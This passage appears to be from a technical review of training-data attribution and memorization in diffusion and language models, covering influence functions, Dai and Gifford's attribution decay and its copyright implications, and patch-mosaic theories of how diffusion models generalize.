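Artistic styles were harder to attribute. Murata and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on 60 styles and tested 16 of them. GUDA and retraining identified the same most influential style for 45.6% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity, 4.7% for Wang and colleagues' method, and about 6% for random guessing. Retraining left a style out of only the extra training data. Stable Diffusion's original training data probably included similar art, so the test can't show what the model would be like if it had never been trained on the style.

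*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* proposes combining diffusion models trained on separate sources. Recombining the models without one source then gives the exact effect of leaving it out. This result applies to the combined system, not to an ordinary model trained on all the sources together.

### Facts and reasoning in language models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, approximating the Hessian layer by layer. In smaller models, the influential passages tended to share words with the output, while in larger models they more often shared its theme. But influence nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases, which suggests that the models had learned the phrases in only one order.

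In 2024, Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning questions, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and these documents mostly differed from one question to the next. For reasoning questions, the answer seldom appeared there. The influential documents instead tended to demonstrate a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents influenced many questions of the same type. Even for factual questions, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting the fact were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

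Neither study retrained its models without the high-ranking documents, so those documents might have shared some other feature with the question. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on small models with the GPT-2 design, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences, using only cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong.

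One pattern was the choice between "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". To isolate it, the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern varied widely by pattern. With the best method, it was 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for "himself" and "herself". An ordinary keyword search found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time. It also matched the best influence method on one of the other three patterns, but did worse on the remaining two and on facts.

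Facts were also difficult to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Such sentences were a tiny fraction of the more than 5 million searched, so 26% is far better than chance. But removing the sentences about the tested facts lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model apparently learned many of the facts from other text. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, and much larger models may behave differently.

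### Influence without resemblance

A training sentence can teach part of what an output needs. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the high-ranking sentences that lacked the full grammatical pattern contained a related one. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" supports "The boy hurt himself" because it also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested such sentences by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the full pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

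An example can also affect an output by making a competing answer more or less likely. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw could help a model name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw would no longer be a strong alternative. A search for text resembling the answer "Prague" would probably miss those sentences.

Some unexpected results come from the method rather than the model. About 22% of the most influential sentences for the Wikipedia facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues trace this to a common adjustment that scales every gradient to the same length. This stops unusual examples from dominating, as the 9 did in the one-parameter model, but it also gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a whole sentence.

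## What follows if removing any one example leaves the output unchanged?

Influence functions and related methods only estimate what a model would have produced without a training example. Dai and Gifford instead designed an image generator from which they can remove any example exactly, without retraining. They found that the more images such a model trains on, the less its output changes when they remove any one image, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. They call this attribution decay. They conclude that holding one source responsible for an output is practically impossible with current image generators, and suggest that this could weaken copyright claims.

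### A model with removable parts

Normally every training image can affect every parameter, so nobody can cleanly remove one image's contribution from a finished model. Dai and Gifford use an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different selection of the images. At every step of generation, each model predicts the noise in the picture, and the ensemble averages the predictions. To remove a training image, they switch off every model that trained on it and average the rest. They then generate the picture again from the same prompt and random noise.

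The selections must be arranged so that removing one image doesn't remove others too. Suppose there are four components, A to D, and each image goes to a different pair:

| Image | Components that train on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | A, D |
| 4 | B, C |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | C, D |

Removing image 1 means switching off components A and B. The other two components, C and D, have between them trained on all five remaining images. The method works for any number of images, as long as each goes to the same number of components and no two go to the same set. Switching off image 1's components would also remove image 2 only if image 2 had gone to no other components. Since both images go to the same number of components, their sets would then be identical, which the method doesn't allow.

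If each image goes to half of n components, the number of images the ensemble can handle is

n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!)

Four components are enough for 6 images, and 22 are enough for 705,432. Each extra component roughly doubles the number of images, so the number of components needed grows only logarithmically with the number of images. By this formula, 34 components would be enough for more than two billion images.

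*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier account of the work, describes ensembles of 22 or 24 components, each trained on about half the data. Removing one training image means switching off every component that trained on it, which is about half of them. This removes the image's influence completely, but losing those components can also change the output in other ways. The method is therefore more likely to overstate an image's influence than to understate it.

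The ensembles were also reasonable image generators. Their FID scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two from those of ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. Their pictures were blurry when the training sets were small, but the ensembles improved relative to the ordinary models as the training sets grew.

### The largest change from one removal

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford remove every unit of the training data (an image, a person or an artist) in turn. Their measure of attributability is

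counterfactual radius = largest distance between the original picture and any picture generated with one unit removed

Suppose a model is trained on the work of three artists, and removing each artist's work in turn changes a generated picture by 2, 3 and 40. The radius is 40, and the third artist's work clearly mattered. If the changes were 2, 3 and 3, the model could have produced nearly the same picture if any one of the three artists' work had been left out.

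They trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, faces and art. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the number of images divides the radius by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, training set size accounted for 85% of the variation in the radius measured in pixels (R² = 0.85) and 59% when the radius was measured with OpenCLIP embeddings, which reflect what a picture shows.

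The decline is more striking because a larger training set also offers more units to remove, and so more chances of a large change. The units were single images in 16 of the ensembles, people in six and artists in two. The radius was smaller for the largest training sets in all three groups.

The radius may fall as the training set grows because each removal takes away a smaller share of the set. One image is 0.4% of a set of 256 but 0.0006% of a set of 162,770. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided sets of handwritten digits of different sizes into 96 units each, so that each removal always took away about 1% of the images. The radius still fell as the set grew from 256 to 8,192 digits. It also fell when the models followed text prompts or category labels, and when every image appeared equally often during training.

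To check that the ensembles weren't causing the decline, the researchers also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models. Two used full sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and the other 1,280 each used one of those sets with a single image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the effect is real, but ordinary models have shown it only on small sets of very simple images.

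A radius of exactly zero is almost impossible for ordinary pictures, because tiny numerical differences between models change at least a few pixels. Dai and Gifford therefore trained another ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (0.4%) stayed exactly the same no matter which of 190 random groups, each of about 316 training digits, the researchers removed. The claim that outputs are "often" unattributable therefore depends mostly on treating small changes as negligible, which requires a judgment about how small a change must be.

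The largest training set in the study is also about 6,000 times smaller than the roughly one billion images used to train some commercial models. Dai and Gifford (2024) extrapolated the trend to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to notice. That seems plausible for a typical picture, but the trend describes averages over 25 to 100 pictures per ensemble, and so few pictures would rarely include an unusual one. The researchers acknowledge that models trained on about a billion images still produce near copies, at a rate of around one in a million.

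### When the nearest image is not a cause

If removing one image usually changes an output very little, the training image that looks most like the output may have had little influence on it. Dai and Gifford tested this by finding the training image nearest to each generated picture and removing the unit that contained that image. They then generated the picture again and searched the full training set, including the removed unit, for the nearest match. If the match still came from the removed unit, they concluded that the unit had not been responsible for the original picture.

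A match can also change for unrelated reasons, such as the loss of other components, so they corrected for this:

false attribution rate = share of matches that stay the same without the matched unit / share that stay the same without a random other unit

If 60% of matches remain after removing the matched unit and 80% remain after a random removal, the rate is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so about three quarters of the original attributions were wrong.

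The false attribution rate rose with the size of the training set, whether the search compared pixels or embeddings. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the picture substantially. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture close to an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the generated picture largely unchanged.

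The seven collections differ in content as well as size, so Dai and Gifford also trained 62 ensembles on subsets of a single collection of digits, and did the same with pictures of clothing. The rate rose almost steadily as the subsets grew, but at different speeds for digits and clothing. A similarity search is therefore a worse guide to what caused an output when the training set is large, and how much worse depends on the kind of image.

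A weakness of the false attribution rate is that it checks only whether the nearest match changes. Removing a training image could noticeably alter the output, but the new output could still be closest to that image. The formula would then count the original attribution as false, even though the image had some influence.

### Models with no training images in common

Other experiments have gone further and replaced the whole training set. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and drew pairs of sets with no images in common. They trained one diffusion model on each set in a pair, then gave both models the same random noise.

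| Photographs in each set | What the two models produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face, unlike the images in either set |

The result for 100,000 photographs is stronger evidence than removing any single example. The face can't have depended much on anything found only in the first set, because the second model produced nearly the same face without it. Filtering out duplicates was essential, since a photograph in both sets could have led both models to copy it.

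*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar agreement between models with different designs. Those models had trained on the same images, so their agreement doesn't show that particular images were unnecessary. But the researchers also trained a model on 50,000 pictures generated by another model, so the new model never saw the original photographs. When the two models started from the same noise, they usually produced nearly the same picture, with 80% of pairs having an SSCD similarity above 0.6.

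The length of training matters as well as the number of images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two models, each on a separate set of only 2,048 faces. The models generated nearly identical pictures until memorization began, and then each moved toward its own training images. In related tests on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs, doubling the number of images roughly doubled the number of training steps before copying began. After equally long training, about 1% of the outputs were copies for the largest set, compared with 100% for smaller sets.

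Training images can start to affect outputs before any copies appear. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 faces. The models' outputs were most alike early in training, then diverged toward each model's own training images while the models were still getting better at removing noise from new photographs. During this time, the ratio test flagged fewer than one output in 1,000 as a copy. Comparing models trained on separate data can therefore reveal a dependence on the training set that a search for copies misses.

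Agreement between two models also doesn't show that either has learned everything about faces. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. A simple formula using only each set's average image and how its pixels vary together predicted much of what the models produced. When the researchers split the faces so that these statistics differed, the models agreed much less. Two random halves of a collection are nearly interchangeable, but removing a particular kind of image may still change the output.

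Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, reran Kadkhodaie and colleagues' models, which add fresh noise at each step of generation. The average similarity between pictures was 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different. Changing only the starting noise made little difference. Because the added noise determines which face appears, researchers who don't keep it the same between runs could mistake a random change for the effect of missing data. Emmerling and colleagues also found strong agreement between models trained on separate sets of only 500 butterfly pictures, so agreement does not require a large training set.

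*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) added varying amounts of noise to photographs and gave them to two models, each trained on a different set of 100,000 photographs. Even with training sets this large, the models' outputs diverged when there was little noise to remove. The two models may therefore generate the same face, but with the finest details still dependent on their own training images.

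### A hundred copies of one photograph

An output can be a copy even if removing any one training example leaves it unchanged. A reproduction of the famous photograph with 100 copies in the training set would have a counterfactual radius close to zero, because 99 copies remain after any single removal. The false attribution rate has the same problem. If a search matches the output to one of the copies, the output still matches that copy after its removal from the training set, so the test counts a correct identification of the photograph as false.

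Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock could break it alone, the window would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. It would be absurd to conclude that neither rock broke the window. Similarly, no single copy of the photograph was necessary, but the copies together were.

Examples can also matter together when there are no duplicates, because small influences add up. Suppose the one-parameter model from the discussion of influence functions trains on 100,000 numbers with an average of 5. Removing a single 9 moves the center of its curve by 0.00004. If the data include 10,000 nines, removing all of them moves the center from 5 to about 4.56. Thousands of pictures in one style could similarly affect an image generator, even if removing any one made no visible difference.

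The remedy is to remove all the related examples together. Dai and Gifford's tests with people and artists do this to some extent, and they are the most informative part of the study for anyone worried about a whole body of work. But grouping by artist works only if the group includes every image that reproduces or imitates the artist's work. Removing only the artist's own pictures leaves in other people's photographs of those pictures and paintings by imitators.

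You also can't remove an arbitrary group of images from a diffusion ensemble after training. If each image goes to a random half of 22 components, removing one image leaves 11 components, removing two leaves about five or six, and removing three leaves about three. If 100 copies of an image are assigned separately, every component will almost certainly have trained on at least one, so removing them all would leave no model. Someone would have to find the copies before training and assign them to the same components. Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested removing several sources together.

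Attribution methods can pass their tests even though attribution decay is real, because most of those tests remove hundreds or thousands of highly ranked images at once, not a single unit. In the published study, Dai and Gifford say that their findings don't rule out attributing an output to a larger group, but they think the findings make further progress unlikely for single images, people and artists.

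They suspect that attribution decay happens because the features a model needs appear many times in its training set. If so, removing duplicates should reduce copying, as other researchers have found, and may also make the remaining outputs easier to attribute, because each image would have fewer substitutes. A low radius would then sometimes indicate a badly cleaned training set rather than an inventive model.

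If redundancy in the training data explains attribution decay, Dai and Gifford expect other kinds of model to show it too, since redundancy is a property of the data, not the model. They tested only diffusion models, and whether language models show attribution decay is still an open question. If they do, the effect would probably vary between examples, since the near-duplicate notices about stock options scored almost zero for counterfactual memorization and the unusual announcement scored 0.65.

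### Does an unattributable picture refute access?

In American law, independently creating a work that resembles an older one does not infringe its copyright. A copyright owner therefore has to show copying, usually with evidence that the other party had access to the original and that the two works are similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability could rebut the claim of access, on the grounds that a model that would have produced the same picture without the work didn't need access to it.

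They cite a guide to clean-room procedures, which software companies have used to defend themselves against copyright claims. In a clean room, programmers who have never seen a rival's code write a program that does the same job. If the two programs are alike, the similarity can't come from copying. An ensemble with one painting removed is like those programmers, because none of its remaining components trained on that painting.

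Programmers in a clean room must not have seen the original code or any copies of it. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, considers David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai told Yavuz that any such case would be speculative, but that a model trained without Hockney's work might still produce something like the painting if traces of it remained in the data, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. Yavuz notes that someone could then argue in court that there was no infringement.

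The output can't be attributed to any one example because the training data is redundant, and that redundancy is also the best reply to this argument. Someone who copies a poster of *A Bigger Splash* has copied Hockney's composition without seeing the canvas, and a model that learned the composition from reproductions is in a similar position. Zhang and colleagues' experiment provides a more extreme case, in which a model trained on another model's pictures had no access to the original photographs, but what it learned still came from them through the other model.

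Another problem with the argument is that access depends on what the developer actually had, and in these cases the painting was in the training set. The experiment tests what a different model would have done without it. The result may help a court decide whether a resemblance is a coincidence, but the developer still used the painting. The result also doesn't affect the many lawsuits about copying works for training, which don't depend on any particular output.

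Dai himself pointed out to Yavuz that the result would be odd for anyone who regards training as infringement, because "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." A developer who took a million pictures without permission would have a better defense than one who took a thousand.

Gifford sees the finding more favorably. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), he calls the models creative and says they produce new outputs rather than simply copying. He thinks this raises questions about fair use, whether the outputs can be copyrighted, and how to pay authors. He also wants companies to redesign their models so the companies can show that outputs don't derive from individual people or works. The published study suggests doing this by generating pictures until one has a small enough radius.

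A filter that rejects an output if removing any one training example changes it would catch a copy of a picture that appears once in the training set. It would miss a copy of a photograph that appears 100 times, unless someone had grouped the copies beforehand. Widely reproduced works are among the most likely to be memorized, so the filter would be weakest where copying is most likely, and a separate similarity search would still be necessary.

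The study's experiments did not test outputs that look exactly like an artist's work as a separate group, so they don't establish Gizmodo's claim that removing the work from the training data leaves even these outputs the same. If a model almost perfectly reproduces a picture that appears only once in the training data, memorization is the more likely explanation, and removing the picture would probably change the output.

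James Grimmelmann, the law professor who co-wrote *The Files are in the Computer*, says in MIT's article that attribution, if it worked, would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. The study gives reason to think that attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. For Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, a more useful experiment would remove the painting together with every reproduction, parody and close imitation, although someone would have to decide which pictures count as imitations. If the model still produced the same splash beside the same diving board, coincidence would be a more credible explanation.

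## Can a sample far from every training example still be assembled from training pieces?

A generated picture can be far from every training image even if each small part of it closely matches part of one. Researchers understand this best for diffusion models, because there is an exact formula for what a perfectly trained one would do. Under that formula, the model could only return its training images, which leaves the puzzle of how real models produce new ones.

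### A perfect denoiser can only copy

Suppose a program has added noise to one of the training images x₁ … xₙ, and the model receives the noisy result, x. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out the best possible response:

1. Calculate how likely it is that each training image was the original. The likelihood is higher for images closer to x.
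2. Average all the training images, using these likelihoods as weights. This average has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate of the original.
3. Move x toward the average.

Since the noisy image is √ᾱₜ times the original plus noise with variance 1 − ᾱₜ, the weight of training image i is proportional to

exp(−|x − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ|² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ)))

and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The direction in which x should move, called the ideal score, is

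score = (√ᾱₜ · Σ wᵢxᵢ − x) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

A model that predicts the noise perfectly has learned this score, because the predicted noise is just the score multiplied by −√(1 − ᾱₜ).

Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, black (−1) and white (1), and the noisy pixel x is 0.3. When ᾱₜ is 0.1 and the noise is strong, white gets a weight of 0.55 and the weighted average is 0.1, close to gray. When ᾱₜ is 0.9 and little noise is left, white gets a weight of 0.997 and the average is 0.99. As x approaches a training image, that image's weight grows, which pulls x closer. By the end, one image has nearly all the weight and x has become a copy of it.

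Real models come close to this only when the training set is small. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained the image generator EDM on CIFAR-10 and counted copies with the ratio test. With all 50,000 images, none of the 10,000 samples they checked was a copy. With 1,000 images and ten times the usual amount of training, more than 90% were copies. With a wider network, at least 90% of samples were copies for training sets of up to about 5,000 images, instead of about 1,000.

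Most ways of failing to meet the training objective would produce noise or incoherent images, so a model that generates good new images must fail in a particular way.

### Mosaics of patches

Many image generators use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Kamb and Ganguli point out two consequences, which they call locality and equivariance. Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

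They then worked out the best score a network with these limits can achieve. The formula is almost the same, but each pixel now has its own weights, computed by comparing only the patch around that pixel with patches of the training images. Two distant pixels can therefore move toward different training images. Equivariance also allows a patch to match training patches from any position, so a texture from the corner of one photograph can appear in the middle of a new picture. Without locality, an equivariant model could produce only shifted copies of whole training images.

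Kamb and Ganguli prove that when generation converges, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. The generated image is therefore a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

The paper's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Suppose each image is 32 by 32 pixels, the window is 3 by 3, and the edges wrap around. Under the ideal score, the weights depend on the sum of all 1,024 pixel values, so the whole picture turns either black or white. Under the local score, each pixel's weights depend only on the nine values in its window. In the resulting picture, every pixel is black or white and matches the majority color in its window.

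Many pictures satisfy this rule. The left half can be black and the right half white, because a pixel at the border still has six pixels of its own color in its window, counting itself. A lone white pixel on a black background would break the rule. So would a white square with sharp corners, since a corner pixel has only four white pixels in its window. But a 4-by-4 white square without its four corner pixels is allowed. If we divide the picture into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and each block either contains one of these rounded squares or doesn't, two training images already give 65,536 possible pictures.

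The half-black picture differs from each training image at half of its pixels, which is the largest distance a black-and-white picture can have from its nearest training image. Yet seven eighths of its 3-by-3 patches match a training patch exactly, and the rest match at six of their nine pixels, so the patch distance is close to zero. A search that compared whole pictures would find no close match, even though the training images supplied every piece.

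A 3-by-3 patch of a new photograph, such as a bit of sky or the edge of a sleeve, probably has a near-perfect match in any large collection, so a low patch distance alone isn't evidence of copying. As with runs of words, interpreting the distance requires a baseline and the patch size.

### How well the formula predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. In the trained networks, the window that affected each pixel was large early in generation and shrank later. They adjusted the formula's window to match and tuned no other setting.

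Their measure of agreement, r², is 1 for a perfect prediction.

| Network | Formula | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, best match for each dataset | Local score | 0.94–0.96 |
| With attention, CIFAR-10 | Local score | 0.77 |
| With attention, CIFAR-10 | Ideal score | 0.48 |

Some combinations of network and dataset did a little worse, with medians as low as 0.89. Even so, the formula predicts individual pictures, including ones far from the training data, without training a network. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) points out that the formula requires a sum over every training patch. For CIFAR-10, that is about 51 million patches for each pixel at every step.

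Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs have formed elsewhere.

Attention layers let distant parts of an image affect each other directly, which violates the formula's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared 100 pictures from a CIFAR-10 model with attention to the formula's mosaics. Some pictures were incoherent and closely resembled the mosaic, while others were coherent but looked little like it. In the largest group, the network had produced a clear object where the mosaic had a vague shape, often with a smoother background. Attention seems to turn a mosaic into a coherent picture, but the theory doesn't explain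 how. Many modern generators use attention, so patch mosaics only partly explain what they do.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models that generate discrete tokens instead of continuous pixel values. Its weights depend on how many tokens in a patch differ from those in a training patch. As the window grows to cover the whole image, the formula again produces only copies.

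### Is the network or the data responsible?

In 2025, Lukoianov and colleagues challenged the idea that locality has to come from the network's design. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes their argument. The Wiener filter, the best linear method for removing noise, estimates each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with weights that depend on how pixels vary together in the training set. Nearby pixels vary together most in ordinary photographs, so the filter is local. In aligned portraits, the filter also uses distant pixels that vary together, such as those of the two eyes.

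Trained networks show the same patterns. Lukoianov and colleagues changed which pixels a network relied on by making edits to the training images that were too small for people to notice. The Wiener filter predicted networks' outputs better than several recent formulas based on the ideal denoiser. Combining the filter's data-based windows with Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the most accurate predictions.

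Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither locality nor the data is a sufficient explanation. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and generated images from each, starting from the same noise. The variants differed slightly, for example in the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen the window that affects each pixel.

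| Network | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels, standard window | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap around, standard window | Features in the wrong places |

Every variant was trained on the same data, so the data can't explain these differences. The size of the window can't explain them all, since the last two variants had the standard window. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the limits of its network suit the kind of data it learns from. The experiment shows that the same data can lead to copies, new faces or a mess, though small design changes may matter more with only 1,000 training faces than they would in a commercial model.

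Patches are only one possible kind of piece. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* treats data as a hierarchy where small features combine into larger ones, as letters combine into words and words into phrases. In its artificial grammars, the number of examples needed to learn the rules grows only polynomially with the size of each example. A model that has learned such rules can assemble pieces at several scales, so describing its samples as mosaics of fixed-size patches would be too simple.

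### When copying begins

A network that can memorize its training set doesn't do so immediately. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale faces and tracked image quality and the share of generated images that were copies. Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 150,000 steps for 512 faces and 1.2 million for 4,096. After 11 million steps, the network trained on 32,768 faces still removed noise from held-out faces almost as well as from training faces.

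The model therefore produces good new images for a period, which gets longer as the training set grows. At these rates, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces would start copying before its images were good.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later in training when there were more images, even when they used the entire training set at every step. The model had then processed each image equally often whatever the size of the set, so the delay can't be explained by each image in a large set coming up less often. They attribute it to the shape of the ideal score, which has a broad, smooth part that is nearly the same for any sample of faces and sharp details that depend on the particular images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the sharp details take longer to learn when there are more images.

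Doubling a network's width roughly halved the time it took to reach both stages. A network lacks the capacity to memorize a large enough training set, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues tested networks with only 1 million to 16 million parameters and used a simpler training algorithm than most developers do. With the more common algorithm, the same two stages appeared on artificial data after far fewer steps. Their figure of 300 steps per image is therefore specific to this experiment, but the proportional delay agrees with Favero and colleagues' results.

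### Isolated images

A single model can copy some training images and also produce new ones. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) derives a rule for which images it will copy. The rule depends on the expected number of training examples within a fixed distance of a point. This number is P × p, where P is the number of training examples and p is the share of the true distribution within that distance. In the limit of very high dimension, the model memorizes where this number shrinks toward zero and generalizes where it grows.

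Suppose there are 50,000 training images. If the ball around an ordinary picture contains one thousandth of the distribution, about 50 training images should fall inside it, and the model can blend them. If the ball around a strange picture contains one millionth, the expected number is 0.05. If a training image does fall inside that ball, it has no neighbors to be blended with, so the model can only reproduce it.

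Merger and Goldt tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. They measured each training image's isolation by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbors, then checked how strongly the image dominated the generated samples closest to it. Isolated images dominated more, and the models copied them more often. The relationship almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the generated samples with held-out photographs. The models copied cars and trucks, which vary a lot, more than airplanes and ships, which often share a blue background. They also copied portraits of people in hats more than portraits of people without them.

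The ratio test may exaggerate this pattern. Suppose a blurry copy is at distance 2 from its original. If the next training image is at distance 12, the ratio is 0.17 and the test flags the copy. If the next is at distance 5, the ratio is 0.4 and an equally blurry copy passes. The held-out photographs don't settle this, because they aren't blurry copies of anything. The rule also assumes that neighbors are different images. A hundred copies of one photograph crowd its surroundings but make copying more likely.

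Gu and colleagues found a weak effect in the opposite direction, with models trained on more varied sets memorizing less. Both results can be right, because Merger and Goldt compared images within one model, while Gu and colleagues compared separate models. A varied set may be harder for a network to memorize as a whole.

Local coverage may also explain a surprising result from Gu and colleagues. They attached random labels to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a model to generate images by label. More than 65% of its samples were copies, whereas training on the same images without labels had produced none. Merger and Goldt suggest that a label or prompt restricts the examples that contribute to an output. Each random label applies to only part of the training set, so the images that share a label have fewer neighbors.

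### Too few ways to vary

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a model can vary a sample. It shows Stable Diffusion pictures that resemble one training image but are far from it in pixel distance. The model can change some aspects, such as color or texture, but keeps others, such as the layout, fixed.

Their measure is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a sample can change while remaining something the model could produce. A portrait might allow changes in pose, lighting, expression and many other things. If the number is zero, the model can produce only that exact image. Ross and colleagues propose that memorization occurs where this number is too small, and they distinguish two causes:

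- In overfitting-driven memorization, the model allows fewer kinds of variation than the real data does. More data or a better model should help.
- In data-driven memorization, the real data itself allows little variation. Duplicates have this effect, and so does a prompt that names one artwork, such as "The Great Wave off Kanagawa". A better model would still produce the same picture, so the remedy is to change the data.

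Comparing a model's performance on training and held-out data can't reveal data-driven memorization. If a famous photograph makes up a real share of the images on the web, it will turn up in both sets.

Ross and colleagues observed both kinds of copying in a small experiment. They trained a model on 100 points drawn from a distribution with two parts, a circle and a single point at its center. By chance, one training point on the circle had no close neighbors. The model produced near copies of that isolated point, which was overfitting, and exact copies of the center, which was correct. Merger and Goldt's rule would also predict the copying of the isolated point.

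On CIFAR-10, Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of two models and sorted the likely copies by hand. Copies generally had lower estimated dimensions than other images. This was true even of partial copies, although the training images they came from were about as varied as usual. In Stable Diffusion, 86 images known to be memorized also had lower estimates than several thousand others. The method needs neither the caption nor a search of the training set, which is an advantage when that set contains billions of images.

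However, a plain object on a plain background also has a low dimension, simply because there is little in it to vary, so the estimates for memorized and other images overlap. Nor does a low dimension prove that the output is a training image. In the black-and-white example, no pixel can take an intermediate value, so every mosaic has a dimension of zero, but only two of the mosaics are in the training set. (Ross and colleagues assume a model whose outputs follow the real data fairly closely, which this one doesn't.)

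*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* tracks how a single picture becomes harder to redirect as it is generated. In a model trained on 4,096 faces, one direction of change came to dominate the network's response partway through generation, more strongly for pictures that ended as copies of training images. After that point, small changes to the unfinished picture were much less likely to steer it away from the training image.

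### Interpolation, taken literally

The convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the examples, is a poor guide to whether a sample blends or copies them. The average of two photographs is inside the hull but usually looks like a double exposure. The ideal denoiser's estimate is always inside the hull, because it is a weighted average, yet that denoiser can only produce copies. The hull of the all-black and all-white images contains only uniform grays, so every mosaic that mixes black and white counts as extrapolation, even though every pixel comes from a training patch.

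The theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite, that new points almost never fall inside the hull, has a geometric explanation. In a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, almost all of the volume is close to the surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* also uses this fact to explain why generalizing requires extrapolation. The inner ball of radius 0.99 holds less than one ten-trillionth of the volume, so a random new point almost certainly lies at a distance of about 1 from the center.

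In so many dimensions, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular. Among 50,000 training points, the one farthest along the new point's direction is typically only about 0.08 of the way to the new point. A weighted average of training points can't be farther along that direction than the farthest of them, so the new point is well outside the hull.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the hull has no volume. For example, three points in a room form a flat triangle, and a fourth point placed at random will almost never land on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

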